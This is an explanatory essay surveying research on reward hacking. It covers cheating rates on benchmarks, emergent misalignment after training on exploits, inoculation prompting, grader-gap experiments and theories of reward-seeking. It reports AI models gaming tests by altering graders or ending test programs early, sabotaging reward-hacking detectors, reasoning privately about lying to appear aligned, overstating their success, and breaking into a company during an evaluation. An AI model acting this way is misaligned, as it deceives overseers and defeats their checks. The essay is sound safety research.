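Models that nobody has deliberately trained to cheat also cheat, sometimes in most of their attempts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collected recent cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of one coding benchmark, mostly by trying to access the grading rubric. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a different benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful solutions as the result of finding a known answer.

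These rates depend heavily on the task. An agent can't look up an answer that isn't online, and it has less reason to look if the task is easy. Rogero also reports conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, with GPT models as the exception. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. On a third benchmark, more capable models cheated less.

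Comparisons between models are fairer when every model gets the same tasks. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists the models' reward-hacking rates across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Reward-hacking rate |
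|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan ran the tests and says it paid for them itself and kept full control over the findings. It also runs private evaluations for AI laboratories, so it has commercial ties to the industry it ranks. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but not the reward-hacking one.

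If each scenario were run once and scored pass or fail, the lowest possible rate above zero would be 4 percent, so the 0.8 percent must come from repeated runs or finer scoring. The average also doesn't show how the cheating was distributed. A model with a rate of 50 percent might cheat every time in half the scenarios or half the time in all of them, and a developer would need different fixes in each case.

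The rates show only how often models cheated in these scenarios, not how often they cheat during training or in ordinary use, how much harm the cheating would do, or why they do it. A single rate also does not show whether a model exploited the grader or altered it. A low rate could mean that a model avoids cheating, or that it recognised that it was being tested for cheating and did not cheat for that reason.

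### How far does the cheating spread?

Two Anthropic studies came to different conclusions about whether a model that learns to cheat on tests becomes untrustworthy in other ways. In the first, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model hints about possible exploits and then trained it in real coding environments. One exploit ended the test program before it could report a failure. Another altered the grader by changing the testing software's report so that failed tests appeared as passes.

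Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the researchers had never rewarded. When they asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers came with private reasoning about how to appear well behaved. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one example, in which the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and then prepared a harmless-sounding lie.

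Further training with human feedback helped only partly. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so someone who tested it only in chat could have concluded that the training had worked.

Qi and colleagues published the second study in August 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and nicknamed the result "Hacker Opus". It cheated on many kinds of graded task, but it was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it refused when someone tried to persuade it to escape to the open internet.

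However, the researchers could get the model to do such things if the prompt said that a grader would score it and the grader was clearly visible. Its good behaviour therefore depended on the situation, as it had for the 2025 model after training with human feedback. Unlike this model, the 2025 model also sabotaged work when doing so had no obvious connection to a score.

Some of the difference may be because the 2025 model had gone through pretraining only, whereas Hacker Opus was a version of Claude. But ordinary assistant training is not enough to prevent cheating from spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) took Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had such training, and taught it to cheat on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Its misbehaviour in other settings rose along with its cheating. In one of those settings, an AI trading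 assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for a financial offence.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the effect of training depends on how the model understands the situation. In earlier experiments by Owain Evans and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code made it behave immorally in general, but not when the user had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. Perhaps Hacker Opus treated cheating as an accepted part of passing its training. Anthropic says it already permits exploits during some of Claude's training, which might have encouraged this view, but I know of no experiment that tests this.

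 The difference could also lie in what each study happened to test, since a model can behave well until a particular cue appears.

Other evidence suggests that cheating can at least spread from trivial matters to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained on exploits that did little harm then cheated successfully much more often on tasks where the exploit would do serious harm. The tasks were artificial and each prompt stated how the reward would be calculated, so the result fits the view that cheating spreads from one graded task to another.

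Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. Transluce, a research organisation, examined transcripts of people working with coding agents. Rogero reports that it found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the review of their work. Transluce classed nearly 2 percent as severe. The transcripts show that agents also misbehave outside benchmarks, but can't establish that faulty rewards are the cause.

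### Permission to cheat

Developers can limit the spread without finding every fault in the grader by using inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) prints five versions of a training prompt. The most permissive is a request to cheat whenever possible, because this helps the researchers understand their environments. The strictest is a prohibition, with a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits.

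Suppose two models learn to get a reward of 1 by ending a test program early. The first was told not to cheat, so the reward reinforces disobedience along with cheating. The second was told it could cheat, so the reward reinforces following instructions along with cheating. If training strengthens everything the reward reinforces, the first model is more likely than the second to become disobedient in other tasks.

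The results of MacDiarmid and colleagues fit this explanation. Permission reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the models cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts. The Decoder reports that strict warnings led to much more misbehaviour than permission did. A warning isn't necessarily harmful, though, because if it stopped a model from ever trying an exploit, training would have no disobedience to reinforce.

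Jose and Stastny reproduced the benefit with the Llama model. When given permission to cheat, the model still learned to do so, but its score for wider misbehaviour was very similar to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute also tried to reproduce the Anthropic study, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom. According to Jose and Stastny, it found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. The method therefore doesn't work reliably across models and training setups.

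Giving the model permission to use an exploit leaves the false reward in place. The model still learns the exploit, and may learn it faster, so developers who want working programs must still fix the tests. The method may also hide a problem. Rogero cites Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only when something in the context triggers it. He adds that researchers don't understand well why inoculation works, and that its developers recommend it only as one safeguard among several.

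Permission also has to be present during the training that teaches the exploit. Jose and Stastny tried to provide it in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as acceptable and useful. Afterwards the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. It then learned to cheat faster and misbehaved more than a model not trained on the documents. The four runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, while the five runs without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, those four runs would have the highest scores by chance one time in 126.

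Telling a model in its prompt not to cheat does not reliably prevent cheating. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated in 80 percent of attempts with the original prompt, 70 percent when the prompt told it not to reward hack, and 95 percent when the prompt told it to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended.

### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model that cheats may simply have learned a trick, such as marking every difficult test as one to skip, without knowing why this brings reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general behavior they call reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

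They made two copies of a model and trained them on artificial documents that said opposite things. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and the user prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions − rate when the user wants them

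If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that always follows the user would have a gap of −100, and one that ignores both the user and the grader would have a gap of zero. The test compares two copies because the documents might make comprehensions more common just by mentioning them, which would affect both copies about equally and cancel out.

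Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. The later versions sided with the grader more often. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero. Training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

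The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. How often the latest version kept its promise depended strongly on whether the documents said the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This made only a small difference to the early version.

These versions of o3 had not had safety training, so the results don't describe the released product. Fine-tuning on artificial documents is also an imperfect way to change a belief, as Jose and Stastny's experiment shows. This matters less here because Højmark and colleagues measured what the models did after the fine-tuning, not how they would respond to later training. They also checked their method on a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. That model's grader gap was 86 points, compared with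 33 for the unmodified model.

### Do trained models want reward?

Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour means that reward has become a model's goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

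The agent's past rewards may depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. Both explanations fit, because the two numbers have always been the same. A capable planner would find it worthwhile to test them, for instance by holding a card showing a 1 in front of the camera. If the reward is 1, the agent can keep getting the maximum reward from then on, whatever happens in the world. It then has a reason to stop people from removing the card and to keep gathering resources to make its position safer.

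The argument assumes that the agent plans to get future reward. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) rejects this as a description of the agents that common training methods produce. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to that action, such as noticing rubbish and moving towards the bin. If the robot never pressed the button itself during training, then training did not strengthen a wish to press it. A robot that understood the button might even avoid it, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about.

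The 2024 experiment on reward editing partly supports each side. The model without special training never edited its reward, which fits Turner's point that training has to build the habit. But the trained model sometimes edited code it had never been rewarded for editing, so it had learned something broader than a list of tricks. Even so, it edited its reward less than 1 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that reliably plans for the highest reward. The self-grading experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict that a model will raise its grades when high grades bring reward.

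Inoculation prompting is better evidence for Turner's view. Models that earned reward for the same exploits turned out very differently depending on what the prompt said about those exploits. The reward shaped each policy, but the reward values alone did not determine what the model became. Sabotaging a safety tool also doesn't look like an attempt to get a higher score. This doesn't rule out that some of the models also sought reward.

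The grader-gap experiment and Hacker Opus are better evidence that training can produce a model that pursues a grader's approval. This is consistent with Turner's account, because if predicting what the grader will approve repeatedly leads to reward, training will strengthen that prediction along with everything else that led to the reward. His argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that reward must become the model's goal, but it gives much less reason to think that reward won't.

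In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An agent pursuing a high score would be expected to do this, but a learned habit of inspecting tests could lead to the same behavior. Neither this incident nor the experiments show the later steps in Cohen and colleagues' argument, in which an agent secures lasting control of its reward and defends it against people.

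Several motives would produce the same behaviour in most tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take similar motives just as seriously. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. To tell them apart, researchers could convince a model that a grader will score its work but that the score will never affect its training or deployment. If the model still tried to please the grader, that would suggest it valued the score itself, since a high score would no longer protect any other goal.
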